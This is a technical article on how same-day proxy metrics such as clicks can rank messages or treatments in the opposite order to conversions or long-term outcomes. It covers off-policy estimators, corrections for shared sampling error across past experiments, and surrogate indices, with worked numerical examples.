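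The covariance argument applies to small shifts, which explains the first example. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the general rule that, as a policy moves steadily towards a proxy, the covariance under the current policy determines at each point whether the true objective rises or falls next. Suppose the proxy scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. As the policy moves towards high-scoring messages, average conversion rises from 5.5% to about 6%, by which point about a quarter of users are getting the worst message. Conversion then falls to 1% while the average proxy score keeps rising, so a short live test could measure only the initial improvement.

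Rank correlation also doesn't account for how far apart the scores are. If the worst message scored 50 instead of 10, the rank correlation would still be +0.45, but the covariance would be negative, and even a small shift towards the proxy would lower conversion. It therefore makes sense to report the rank correlation, the covariance and the conversion rate of the message that the proxy ranks highest, all of which can be computed from the same log.

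### Policies that treat people differently

Thumbtack's bandit chooses a message for each user, but the arm-level check averages over all users. An invented example with equal numbers of newcomers and regular customers shows what this can hide:

| | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Conversion with A | Conversion with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomers | 30% | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| Regular customers | 10% | 20% | 12% | 6% |
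| Everyone | 20% | 15% | 8% | 6% |

Message A has more clicks and more conversions overall, so the arm-level correlation is +1. But a program that maximises clicks for each user sends A to newcomers and B to regular customers, which is the wrong choice for both. It converts 5% of users, while sending A to everyone converts 8% and the best personalised policy converts 9%. The covariance is negative within each group, so the averaged formula correctly detects the problem.

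The overall averages can also be uninformative. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, users belong to five equally large segments, and each segment has a different best message, which converts 40% of its users. The other messages each convert 15%. Every message therefore converts 20% of users overall, and the arm averages differ only by chance. The arm-level correlation would be pure noise, even though a policy that matches messages to segments doubles conversion to 40%.

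*Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for rules that decide whom to treat. It shows that a proxy can mislead even if the treatment's effect on it has the right sign for every person. Suppose a characteristic x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the treatment raises the proxy by 3 + 2x and the true objective by 3 − 2x (these numbers illustrate the paper's formula). Everyone benefits on both measures, so treating everyone is the right decision.

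But suppose the budget covers only half the people. Ranking by the proxy selects those with x above 0.5, while ranking by the true objective selects those with x below 0.5, so the two groups don't overlap. The people selected by the proxy gain 1.5 on average, compared with 2 for a random half and 2.5 for those selected by the true objective.

Xu and colleagues turn these comparisons into three measures, all in terms of the true objective and averaged over the whole population:

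| Measure | Compares the proxy-based rule with | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate regret | the best rule within the budget (loss) | 0.5 |
| Surrogate gain | treating nobody | +0.75 |
| Surrogate efficiency | treating people at random within the budget | −0.25 |

The positive gain alone would make the proxy look useful, although a lottery would do better.

They then applied the measures to about 25 million user records from experiments by the advertising company Criteo. The treatment was showing ads, the true objective was a purchase, and the proxies were visiting the advertiser's website and actually being exposed to the ad. They trained four kinds of model to choose which users should get ads, with a budget of 5% to 20% of users. Models trained on either proxy beat random allocation in every case. For example, with a 10% budget, a random forest trained on visits gained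 about 5.5 purchases per 10,000 users, compared with about 6.6 for one trained on purchases and about 0.7 for random allocation.

So a proxy can work well for targeting, at least when it is a step towards a purchase. But the regret figures may slightly understate how far the proxy-based rules fall short of the true best rule, which is unknown. Only 0.23% of users bought anything, so a model trained on purchases is itself far from perfect. At the same 10% budget, the XGBoost model trained on purchases gained about 4.8 per 10,000 users, less than the 6.3 from the LightGBM model trained only on visits.

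For a personalised messaging system, analysts can repeat the arm-level check within a few large groups of users chosen in advance. This would have revealed the problem with newcomers and regular customers, but each group has fewer users, so its arm averages are noisier. Analysts can also use the log to estimate the conversion rate of the proxy-based policy, but this estimate is subject to off-policy estimation error.

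### Messages that nobody has sent yet

The check covers only the arms in the log. This is enough for a bandit that will keep choosing among the same five messages, as long as users' reactions don't change, but it can't reliably predict how a sixth message would rank. Suppose all five messages are plain reminders, and they rank in the same order by clicks as by bookings. A marketer who knows that the bandit rewards clicks may write "You have one unread request" for users who have no request. The new message could get the most clicks and the fewest bookings, and no analysis of the old log could reveal this.

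A company can send each new message to a small random group first and wait for the conversions. Thumbtack's random 10% makes this possible, but it can take a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between conversion rates of 1.0% and 1.1% at the 5% level, a company needs about 160,000 users per message. If it messages a million users a week and sends 10% of them one of five messages chosen at random, each message reaches 20,000 of these users a week. The company would need to send messages for eight weeks, then wait 30 days for the last conversions to arrive.

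## Why an estimated lift can miss a backwards proxy

Companies that don't want to wait months for a live test often use an old log to estimate how a new policy would have performed. If the estimated lift is large enough, they launch the policy. But a policy that maximises a backwards proxy does raise that proxy, so an analyst can estimate the lift correctly and still recommend launching the wrong policy.

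### Three numbers called lift

People use the word "lift" for the gain in the proxy, for the gain in the true objective that an analyst estimates from a log, and for the gain in a live test. Suppose the company with the three messages has a log with 10,000 users per message and wants to know what would happen if it sent message A to everyone:

| Measure | Random message | Always A | Lift (95% confidence interval) |
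| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average proxy | 0.40 | 0.50 | +25% (+23.5% to +26.5%) |
| Conversion | 20% | 10% | −50% (−53% to −47%) |

Both estimates are correct and precise. The analyst can calculate the proxy lift on the day the last message is sent, but has to wait for the conversions to calculate the conversion lift. A company that looks only at the proxy lift in the first row will report a success, and soon afterwards its conversion rate will halve.

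A live test doesn't by itself show whether the proxy is backwards, because the company still has to choose what to count. A one-week test that counts the proxy would again show a lift of about 25%. A live result can also differ from the log estimate for legitimate reasons. Users' reactions may have changed, and a bandit in a live test is still learning, while a log estimate usually describes a finished policy.

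The industry experts brought together by Sigerson and colleagues use "autosurrogate" to mean a common shortcut in which the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, is taken as an estimate of the long-run effect. A company could do the same with a proxy. If it believed that every 1% gain in the proxy brings 0.5% more conversions, it would predict 12.5% more conversions from message A. Multiplying by a positive factor can change the size of a lift but not its sign.

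### How an off-policy estimate works

Each record i in a log contains what the company knew about the user (xᵢ), the message it sent (aᵢ) and the outcome (Yᵢ). Under the old policy, a user described by x received message a with probability p(a | x). Under the new policy, that probability would be π(a | x). The analyst wants the average outcome under the new policy, but the log contains only the outcomes of messages sent under the old policy.

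Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by giving each record a weight:

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

V(IPS) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ Yᵢ

If the new policy would send a message three times as often as the old one did, each user who got that message counts three times. This requires that the old policy sometimes sent every message the new policy might send. The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

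V(SNIPS) = Σ wᵢ Yᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Another approach is to fit a model q(x, a) that predicts the outcome for each user and message, then average its predictions over the messages the new policy would send. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) calls this the direct method. Analysts usually fit the model without regard to the new policy, so it may be most accurate for messages that the new policy would rarely send.

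The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

V(DR) = (1/n) Σ [ q(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ (Yᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Here q(xᵢ, π) is the average prediction for user i under the new policy. The estimate is unbiased if either the model or the probabilities are right.

Suppose a company sends each of 900 users one of three messages, chosen with equal probability. By chance, 320 users get message A, and 32 of those convert. The new policy is "always A", so these 320 users have a weight of 3 and everyone else has a weight of 0. The model wrongly predicts that 12% of users would convert if they got A.

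| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated conversion with A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 3 × 32 / 900 | 10.7% |
| Self-normalised | (3 × 32) / (3 × 320) | 10.0% |
| Direct method | the model's prediction | 12.0% |
| Doubly robust | 12% + 3 × (32 − 0.12 × 320) / 900 | 9.9% |

Inverse propensity scoring overshoots because slightly more than a third of the users happened to get message A. The self-normalised form removes this error and gives the plain average for A, though it has a small bias that disappears as the log grows. The doubly robust estimator corrects the model's mistake.

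After a randomised experiment, the company knows the probabilities. Dudík and colleagues warn that other logs from search and advertising systems rarely have perfect probabilities because of engineering constraints.

If the analyst enters the same-day proxy as Y, all of these formulas estimate the average proxy under the new policy, and none of them includes the true objective. A better model or a larger log only makes that estimate of the proxy more accurate.

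### Why most of the log doesn't count

With K equally likely messages, a policy that always sends the same one matches about one in K records in the log. The matching records have a weight of K and the rest have a weight of 0, so a log of 100,000 users with five messages has an effective sample size of only 20,000. The same holds for a policy that picks one message for each kind of user. A policy that shifts the shares only slightly loses much less of the sample. In the five-message example, the shift from equal shares to shares between 10% and 30% leaves an effective sample size of about 89% of the log.

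A model recovers some of the lost precision, but only by predicting which users convert. If the user data explain 5% of the variation in conversion, the doubly robust estimate still has more than 95% of the variance it would have without those data.

The earlier figure of roughly 160,000 users per message, to separate conversion rates of 1.0% and 1.1%, comes from a standard power calculation. For two groups of equal size, a common rule of thumb is

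users per message = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average conversion rate and d is the difference. The 16 comes from the usual requirements of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The estimate has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero on average, and a difference between two groups has twice the variance of one group's average, so the factor is 2 × 2.8², or 15.7. Here p is 0.0105 and d is 0.001, which gives about 166,000 users per message. A log with five messages would need 830,000 users, and half the difference would require four times as many.

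Most lifts that companies hope for are about this small or smaller, so Lee and colleagues warn that a small lift may be impossible to establish from a log, whichever reward the bandit uses. A large reversal is much easier to detect. By the same rule, the company with the three messages would need only about 200 users per message to detect the difference between A's 10% conversion rate and B's 20%.

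### Narrow intervals around wrong values

Some methods seem to escape this limit because they produce much narrower confidence intervals. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) provides data for checking these methods. For seven days in November 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN recommended items either at random or with a bandit, choosing between the two at random each time. An analyst can therefore estimate the bandit's click rate from the log of random recommendations and compare the estimate with its actual click rate.

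Lee and colleagues did this with the public sample of about 10,000 recommendations. The bandit's click rate in the sample was 0.00420. The direct method gave a 95% interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474, which excludes that value. The intervals from the weighting methods were about 20 times as wide and included it.

However, 0.00420 is itself an estimate based on about 42 clicks, and its 95% interval, roughly 0.003 to 0.0055, contains the direct method's entire interval. The full dataset gives a better standard. Across 12 million recommendations, the bandit's click rate was 0.0050, with a margin of error of 0.00004. The direct method's interval excludes this value too, but its estimate is now too low instead of too high. The interval was therefore too narrow, though the sample alone couldn't show it.

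Lee and colleagues have stronger evidence from the forest data, where the labels give the exact value of every policy. The direct method's interval ran from 0.679 to 0.688, but the true value was 0.729. In simulated data, the method's typical error was about 0.10, while its interval was only 0.017 wide, and the error did not shrink as the log grew from 500 to 50,000 records.

If a model makes the same error in every bootstrap sample, the bootstrap interval does not account for that error. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) reports the same problem with another group of estimators. Their bootstrap intervals miss the true value more often as the estimates become less accurate.

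With little data, the direct method's biased but stable estimate can be closer to the truth than the alternatives. In one of Saito and colleagues' comparisons, with 10,000 records, its typical error was 0.08 percentage points, against 0.12 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.19 for inverse propensity scoring. With 300,000 records, the direct method had the largest error, at 0.10 points, while the other two had improved to about 0.05. Even when its estimate is closer, its interval is still misleading.

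An analyst can also get a narrow interval by mistakenly treating 1,000 bootstrap results as 1,000 separate observations and calculating a confidence interval for their mean. That interval will be about 32 times too narrow. Lee and colleagues recommend using the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

These errors matter even for an analyst who estimates conversions instead of the proxy. If the model's error is larger than the true difference between two policies, the estimated lift can have the wrong sign and still look statistically certain.

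### Equal estimates, unequal learning

Two proxies can also have the same estimated lift and perform very differently in a live system. Lee and colleagues simulated two rewards that both favoured the right message for every user. One was available after every message, the other after only 10% of messages. A program trained on the whole log found the best policy with either reward, so the estimated values were equal.

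They then replayed the log one record at a time, with each bandit choosing a message. If the choice matched the message in the log, the bandit received the reward and learned from it. Otherwise, it skipped the record. Before the two bandits settled, the one with the frequent reward was ahead by as much as 50 percentage points.

The gap was smaller with the simulator from the Open Bandit project, where random choice had a value of 0.641 and the best policy 0.768. After 18,000 records, the bandit reached 0.737 with the frequent reward, or 76% of the possible gain over random choice, and 0.690 with the rare one, or 39%. At Thumbtack, learning also seemed faster with the frequent reward, but the intervals overlapped.

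A bandit learns faster from a proxy that occurs more often, but if the proxy is backwards, the bandit reaches the worst message sooner. Replaying the log and plotting the proxy would make that bandit look better than its competitors, so it makes sense to compare speed only among proxies that have the right sign.

Delay is another reason a live result can differ from an estimate. In another simulation by Lee and colleagues, a bandit whose reward took 14 days to arrive had not settled after 60 days. They estimate the length of a live test by adding the reward's delay, the time needed to collect enough rewards, and the time the true objective takes to mature. More traffic shortens only the time needed to collect rewards.

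### When a lift estimate does reveal the reversal

An estimated lift in the proxy cannot reveal that the proxy is backwards, but a precise estimate of the lift in the true objective can, once enough time has passed. Lee and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that a backwards reward is the kind of error "a lift estimate never sees". Their own evidence that a backwards proxy does harm is a negative lift, a 50% fall in conversions for message A.

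The directionality check uses the same average conversions, so it needs the same 30 days and has the same sampling error, but it combines all the messages into a single test of the proxy. In the five-message example, conversion rises in equal steps from 1.0% for A to 1.4% for E, while the proxy is highest for B and lowest for E. The table shows how many users per message an analyst would need in this example for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, ignoring the small error in the proxy averages.

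| Question | Users per message |
| --- | --- |
| Does A convert less than B? | 166,000 |
| Does always sending B, the proxy's favourite, convert less than random sending? | 70,000 |
| Does B convert less than E, which has the lowest proxy? | 22,000 |
| Is the covariance between proxy and conversion negative across the five messages? | 15,000 |

So with 15,000 to 20,000 users per message, a company would probably detect the reversal while the estimated lift of the message the proxy ranks highest was still inconclusive. Most of this advantage comes from comparing messages that are far apart, since the comparison of B with E needs only about 50% more users. The figures apply only to these five messages.

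The covariance is a kind of lift, because it determines how much conversions change when a policy shifts slightly towards messages with a high proxy. Estimating the conversion lift of that policy amounts to the covariance version of the check.

Analysts rarely estimate the lift of such a policy, because they usually evaluate the finished policy they want to launch. If a bandit trained on a proxy shows no gain in conversions, the proxy may be backwards, the bandit may have had too little data, or its five messages may be equally good. At Thumbtack, once Lee and colleagues used correct intervals, no candidate reward clearly beat the existing policy, so the lift estimates gave no reason to drop the same-day reward. The sign check did give a reason to drop it, but only as a warning.

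### Combining early signals with late outcomes

A company doesn't have to choose between a fast proxy and a noisy true objective. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, use early signals such as clicks to reduce the noise, but also allow the choice of message to affect the outcome in ways the signals don't capture. With s for the early signals, they split the expected long-term outcome in two:

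expected Y = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

The part g depends only on the user and the early signals, and h is what the message adds or takes away among users with the same signals. The surrogacy assumption amounts to saying that h is zero. Here is an example with invented click rates in which it isn't:

| Message | Users who click | Conversion of clickers | Conversion of others | Overall conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
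| A | 50% | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 38% | 8% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 65% | 15% | 30% |

On every message, users who click convert more often than users who don't, but the message with the most clicks has the lowest conversion rate. In a log with equal shares of each message, 35.6% of all clickers and 9.6% of all other users convert. An analyst who assumes surrogacy and knows that half of A's recipients click will predict a conversion rate of 22.6% for A. The estimated lift over random sending is therefore 13%, but the true lift is −50%.

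The estimator in the 2024 paper, known as LOPE, avoids this error:

V(LOPE) = (1/n) Σ [ v(xᵢ, sᵢ) (Yᵢ − h(xᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ)) + h(xᵢ, π) ]

The weight v compares how common the signals s are under the new and old policies, and h(xᵢ, π) is the average message effect under the new policy. To estimate "always A" in the example, we can measure each message's effect relative to C. The calculation then has three steps:

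1. Subtract the message effects. For A, they are −49 percentage points among clickers and −11 among others. After the subtraction, users of all three messages convert like C's users, at 65% for clickers and 15% for others.
2. Weight the records. Half of A's recipients click, compared with 40% in the log, so clickers count 1.25 times and others 0.83 times. The weighted average is 40%.
3. Add A's average effect of −30 points, which gives the correct 10%.

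Every record contributes, with a weight close to 1 instead of 3 or 0. The estimate is unbiased if surrogacy holds, or if the model gets the differences between messages right for users with the same signals.

This doesn't necessarily remove the 1/K limit, because the message effects also have to be estimated from the log. If an analyst estimates A's effect only from the people who got A, most of the noise returns. The method helps most when there are many options and a model can share information between them, but then the estimate depends on the model.

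In simulations with 30 options and 200 records, LOPE's mean squared error was 36% lower than the doubly robust estimator's. With 1,000 records, LOPE's error was 71% lower than that of a method assuming surrogacy. At the highest noise level, LOPE identified the better of two policies about 85% of the time, compared with 79% for the other off-policy methods.

Saito and colleagues also tested LOPE at Spotify, in an experiment with three recommendation policies and about four million users. They used clicks, likes and streams from the first week to predict streams in the third week. The doubly robust estimator's mean squared error was 9% to 15% higher than LOPE's. LOPE's improvement was modest and the horizon was short, and they don't report whether any early signal ranked the three policies backwards.

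A program can also learn from both early signals and the true objective. Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025) train a policy this way in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*. They predict the true objective from the user and the message, adjust the prediction when early signals arrive, and correct it with the true outcome where that is available. Because their method uses the signals only to help predict the true objective, even a backwards proxy can be useful.

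This protection weakens if the company also gives the early signals some weight as a goal. Takehi and colleagues do this to reduce noise, and choose the weight by testing policies on part of the log. They also assume that whether an outcome has arrived depends only on the user. Delayed conversions can violate this assumption, because a message introduced last week has fewer complete outcomes, and a purchase can be seen on day 2 while a user can't be counted as not buying until the 30 days are over. A company can leave out users whose 30 days aren't over, or use methods for incomplete follow-up. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) proposes estimators that give extra weight to users with complete follow-up, to make up for similar users without it.

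None of the weighting formulas work for messages that aren't in the log, because the old policy sent them with probability zero. In *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024) run the new policy briefly and then use old data to predict its later results. They assume that people with the same early history can expect the same later results under the old and new policies. In simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, observing the first 10% of the treatment period was enough to predict whether the new policy would do better.

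They also show why an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Two policies can produce identical results until the last step, where one earns a reward of 100 and the other earns nothing, so it is impossible to distinguish them from early data.

The earlier message about a nonexistent unread request would violate the assumption. It may bring many more people to the app than an ordinary reminder, but a much smaller share of them will book. A prediction based on the reminder's visitors could therefore wrongly make the message look better than the reminder.

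## Measuring direction across hundreds of past experiments

A company that has run hundreds of A/B tests can plot each test as a point, with the treatment's effect on the proxy (the treatment group's average minus the control group's) on the horizontal axis and its effect on the true objective on the vertical axis. If the points rise from left to right, treatments that raise the proxy also tend to raise the true objective. If they fall, the proxy is backwards. Medical statisticians check surrogates in a similar way, with one point per clinical trial.

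This is the arm-level check with far more arms and, unlike Bing's check, it doesn't need a panel to label each experiment. But the effects in web experiments are usually tiny compared with their sampling errors, and the errors on the two axes are correlated.

### Errors that both effects share

As with the push notifications, an arm that happens to get unusually keen users does well on both measures. In an A/B test, extra keen users in the treatment group raise both measured effects, while extra keen users in the control group lower both. A plot of one effect against the other across many such experiments will therefore slope upward even if no treatment does anything.

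Write d for a true effect and e for its sampling error:

measured effect on the proxy = d(r) + e(r)

measured effect on the true objective = d(Y) + e(Y)

Random assignment makes the errors average zero whatever the true effects are, so the terms that mix a true effect with an error drop out. Across experiments,

Cov(measured effects) = Cov( d(r), d(Y) ) + Cov( e(r), e(Y) )

The first term on the right is the one the analyst wants. The second is the covariance of the estimation errors, which depends on how users differ. For one arm's averages, this covariance is c / m, where c is the within-arm covariance of the proxy and the true objective and m is the number of users per arm. An effect is the difference between two arms' averages, so the covariance of its errors is 2c / m.

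In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) give clickbait as an example of the two terms having opposite signs. People who click more also tend to convert more, but a treatment that makes headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce conversions.

The numbers in this example are invented. Across users, clicks have a standard deviation of 5 and purchases 0.5, and their correlation is +0.4, so c is 1. Across treatments, the true effects have standard deviations of 0.01 clicks and 0.001 purchases per user, and their correlation is −0.6. The table gives covariances in millionths.

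| Users per arm | True effects | Shared error | Measured effects | Correlation of measured effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | −6 | +200 | +194 | +0.38 |
| 100,000 | −6 | +20 | +14 | +0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | −6 | +2 | −4 | −0.27 |
| 10,000,000 | −6 | +0.2 | −5.8 | −0.55 |

The measured correlation changes sign at about 333,000 users per arm. Below that, the plot slopes upwards even though treatments that raise clicks tend to reduce purchases. Running more experiments of the same size doesn't correct the sign. With 100,000 users per arm, the measured correlation converges to +0.23 as experiments are added.

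At Netflix, the same shared error exaggerated the relation between a short-term metric and a long-term one but didn't reverse it. Bibaut and colleagues plotted the two metrics against each other for 96 comparisons of a treatment with a control. The slope was about 50% steeper when they kept only a million users per experiment than with 15 million.

### Removing the shared error

The simplest remedy is to estimate the covariance of the errors and subtract it. A large company can measure c precisely because it has data on millions of users. In the example with 100,000 users per arm, subtracting 20 from 14 gives the correct −6. Bibaut and colleagues call this the total covariance estimator. It assumes that c is about the same in every experiment and arm.

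On smaller versions of the Netflix experiments, subtraction reduced the median error in the covariance by about 63%. That error was measured against the result of the same subtraction on the full-size experiments, so the comparison shows that the method gives consistent answers with less data, but doesn't independently test whether those answers are right.

The second method, a jackknife, doesn't need c to be constant. An experiment's measured effect is the average of its users' contributions, where each user contributes twice their value if they were in the treatment group and minus twice their value if they were in the control group. Multiplying the effect on the proxy by the effect on the true objective therefore pairs every user's contribution to one with every user's contribution to the other. Only the pairs in which both contributions come from the same user carry the shared error,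 because different users' errors are independent. The jackknife leaves those pairs out by multiplying each user's contribution to one effect by the other effect estimated from all the other users. The drawback is that it has to process every user in every experiment.

A third remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly in half, as already suggested for a single log, and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the true objective in the other. There is then nothing to subtract, but each estimate is noisier because it comes from half as many people.

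*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) instead fits a statistical model that assumes the true effects of all the experiments come from one bell-shaped distribution, and separates their variation from the known sampling errors. The paper illustrates the problem with 1,500 simulated experiments. The true effects on the proxy and the long-term outcome have a correlation of 0.2, while the sampling errors have a correlation of 0.7. Because the errors have twice the variance of the true effects, the measured effects have a correlation of about 0.53. In real experiments at Google, the errors for many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with those for the long-term outcome.

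How many experiments would it take to establish that the clickbait proxy is backwards? For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, with normally distributed effects and a perfectly known c, the standard formula for the error in a covariance gives these figures:

| Method | Users per arm | Experiments needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtraction | 100,000 | about 830 |
| Split halves | 100,000 | about 1,460 |
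| Subtraction | 1,000,000 | about 50 |

So with 100,000 users per arm, even several hundred past experiments would probably leave the sign in doubt. A plot of the uncorrected effects would wrongly look much more conclusive.

### Scoring a proxy by the decisions it produces

Companies use proxies to decide what to launch, so they can score a proxy on the decisions it leads to. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) ask how much the true objective would have improved if a company had applied a given rule, such as "launch the treatment if it raises clicks", to all its past experiments.

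The obvious method is to apply the rule to each experiment and add up the measured effects of the treatments it would have launched. This overstates the gains. A lucky treatment group raises the measured effect on clicks, so the rule launches the treatment, and the same luck then makes the launch look profitable. Chou and colleagues avoid this with cross-validation:

1. Split the users of each experiment into, say, ten random groups of equal size.
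2. Set one group aside and apply the rule to the other nine to choose an arm.
3. Measure the true objective for that arm in the group set aside.
4. Repeat for all ten groups and average over groups and experiments.

For the simple rule that launches whenever the measured effect on the proxy is positive, they derive what each method measures on average. The true gain is proportional to

Cov( d(r), d(Y) ) / √( Var(d(r)) + Var(e(r)) )

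The numerator of the naive estimate is the covariance of the measured effects, which includes the shared error, while the numerator of the cross-validated estimate includes only the covariance of the true effects. The cross-validated estimate is slightly too close to zero, because choosing the arm using data from only nine tenths of the users makes the choice a little noisier.

In the clickbait example with 100,000 users per arm, launching every treatment that raises clicks would change purchases by an average of −1.0 per 10,000 users across experiments, counting unlaunched treatments as zero. The naive estimate of this average is +2.3, and the cross-validated estimate is −0.9.

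Chou and colleagues applied cross-validation to 123 past Netflix tests, mostly of changes meant to increase engagement. They compared the existing launch rule with two rules based on a new proxy. The naive method put one new rule far ahead of the other, while cross-validation rated them about equal. The new rule that Netflix chose would have produced gains in the north star an estimated 33% larger than those from the existing rule. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence for an improvement is only moderate, but switching took little effort.

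Google scores proxies by how often they change significantly and how often those changes are in the right direction. For one of its recommendation systems, Zito and colleagues built a proxy from about 300 experiments. The true objective, or long-term north star, was daily active users in the last week of each 30-day experiment. They tested the proxy on more than 500 experiments from the following six months. It changed significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. In experiments where the long-term north star changed significantly, the proxy also did so 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star.

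In those experiments, the proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term north star. Zito and colleagues have seen such reversals in other analyses, in less than 1% of experiments. That may be a share of all experiments, including those where the north star didn't change significantly, which can't reveal the proxy's sign. If the north star changes significantly in only 5% of experiments, a reversal rate just under 1% could mean that the proxy was wrong in nearly a fifth of those experiments.

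They also found that in experiments where the north star didn't change significantly, decisions based on the proxy would still have been good for the north star on average. But if the same users supply both measurements, shared error would produce the same pattern even with a useless proxy.

Tripuraneni and colleagues use a proxy score that counts the experiments in which the proxy and the long-term outcome change significantly in the same direction, subtracts those in which they change significantly in opposite directions, and scales the result. Unlike the label agreement used at Bing, it penalises a proxy for changing in the wrong direction. Across 307 Google tests, the most sensitive of three metrics changed significantly in 37% of tests and scored 0.22, while the least sensitive changed significantly in 6% and scored 0.61. A weighted combination changed significantly in 18% and scored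 0.67.

They chose the weights of that combination to maximise what they call proxy quality, the correlation between a proxy's measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = Corr( d(r), d(Y) ) / √( 1 + Var(e(r)) / Var(d(r)) )

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. In a small experiment, a precise proxy that is weakly correlated with the long-term outcome can be better than a noisy one that is strongly correlated with it. If the effects are normally distributed around zero, the probability that the proxy has the right sign is 1/2 + arcsin(quality) / π. The combination had an estimated quality of 0.30, so it would have the right sign about 60% of the time. Most of its mistakes would occur when the true effect is small, but 60% is still much lower than most people would expect from a carefully built proxy.

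Counting how often the measured effects on the proxy and the goal have the same sign can also hide a reversal if the count ignores shared error. In the clickbait example with 100,000 users per arm, the measured effect on clicks matches the sign of the true effect on purchases only 42% of the time. It matches the sign of the measured effect on purchases 57% of the time, so a simple count would favour the proxy.

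### The surrogate index

Economists often estimate long-term effects with a surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from early measurements. An analyst fits the prediction model on past users, then runs a new experiment and subtracts the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's. If surrogacy and comparability hold, the difference is an unbiased estimate of the long-term effect.

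If surrogacy fails, the index can also have the wrong sign, because the model is fitted to differences between users. When clicks are the only early measurement, the slope of a linear model is the covariance of clicks and purchases among users divided by the variance of clicks. In the clickbait example this is 1/25, or 0.04 purchases per click, so the index predicts that a treatment that adds one click per 100 users will add 4 purchases per 10,000 users. But the slope across true treatment effects is −0.06, so such a treatment loses 6 purchases per 10,000 users on average.

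Fitting the model on users from past experiments doesn't solve this. Treatments account for almost none of the variation in clicks, so the differences between users still determine the slope. A larger sample would only estimate the wrong slope more precisely. Adding an early measurement that records the harm, such as how often people click and then leave immediately, might restore surrogacy.

Bibaut and colleagues instead fit the index across experiments, using the covariances of the treatments' true effects. In a linear model, this gives an unbiased index for a new treatment if all treatments affect the long-term outcome only through the early measurements, even when users differ in unmeasured ways, such as keenness.

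Treatments may also affect the outcome in ways that don't pass through the early measurements. If those other effects are unrelated to the treatments' effects on the early measurements, the index captures only the part of the long-term effect that passes through these measurements. Clickbait probably violates this condition too, because the headlines that raise clicks most may also disappoint people most. The slope across experiments would still have the right sign for similar headlines, but it wouldn't show what happens when a treatment raises clicks in another way, such as making the page load faster.

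Bibaut and colleagues also adapted a method from econometrics called limited information maximum likelihood. In their simulations, it was more precise than subtraction when treatments worked only through the early measurements. It gave badly wrong answers when treatments also had direct effects, while subtraction still recovered the correct slope.

### When correction makes a ranking worse

Removing the shared error gives a better estimate of how true effects covary, which is a reason for analysts to do it. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, agrees about the estimate but found that removing the error can make a ranking of candidate proxies worse.

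He studied 262 experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando, with a median of 2.25 million customers per arm. The true objective was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it. The 69 candidate proxies were 14 single metrics and 55 combinations of them.

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from true differences between experiments. Profit had a reliability of 0.104, so about 90% of the variation in its measured effects was sampling error. The confidence interval included zero. The median reliability of the candidates was 0.759.

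Provenzano checked the candidates without using any of the disputed corrections. He split each experiment's customers in half and measured how well each candidate's effects in one half agreed with the effects on profit in the other. He then compared this agreement with the correlation between the candidate's sampling errors and those of profit, which mainly reflects how the candidate and profit correlate across customers. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.65 across candidates (95% interval 0.43 to 0.80), so candidates with a higher correlation with profit across customers also tended to have a higher one across treatments.

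The shared error is therefore useful for ranking, and an example of Provenzano's shows why removing it can hurt:

| Candidate | True-effect covariance | Shared error | Measured covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Candidate A is better, and it ranks first in both columns of covariances. But the measured covariances differ by 0.8 and the corrected ones by 0.2. Each measured covariance is uncertain because the archive contains a limited number of experiments, and subtracting a precisely known quantity leaves that uncertainty unchanged. To rank A above B as reliably with the corrected covariances as with the measured ones, an analyst would need a standard error four times smaller, which takes 16 times as many experiments.

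Provenzano then simulated archives that resembled Zalando's, so that he knew the correct ranking. He gave every method the exact covariance of the sampling errors. The table shows pair accuracy, the share of candidate pairs that a method ordered correctly. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Score used to rank the candidates | Shared error | Pair accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope, corrected only for noise in the proxy's effects | kept | 85% |
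| Correlation of measured effects | kept | 82% |
| Correlation of sampling errors alone | used as the score | 79% |
| Slope, corrected for the noise and some of the shared error | partly removed | 79% |
| Slope after subtraction | removed | 73% |
| Covariance after subtraction, divided by the spread of the proxy's true effects | removed | 64% |

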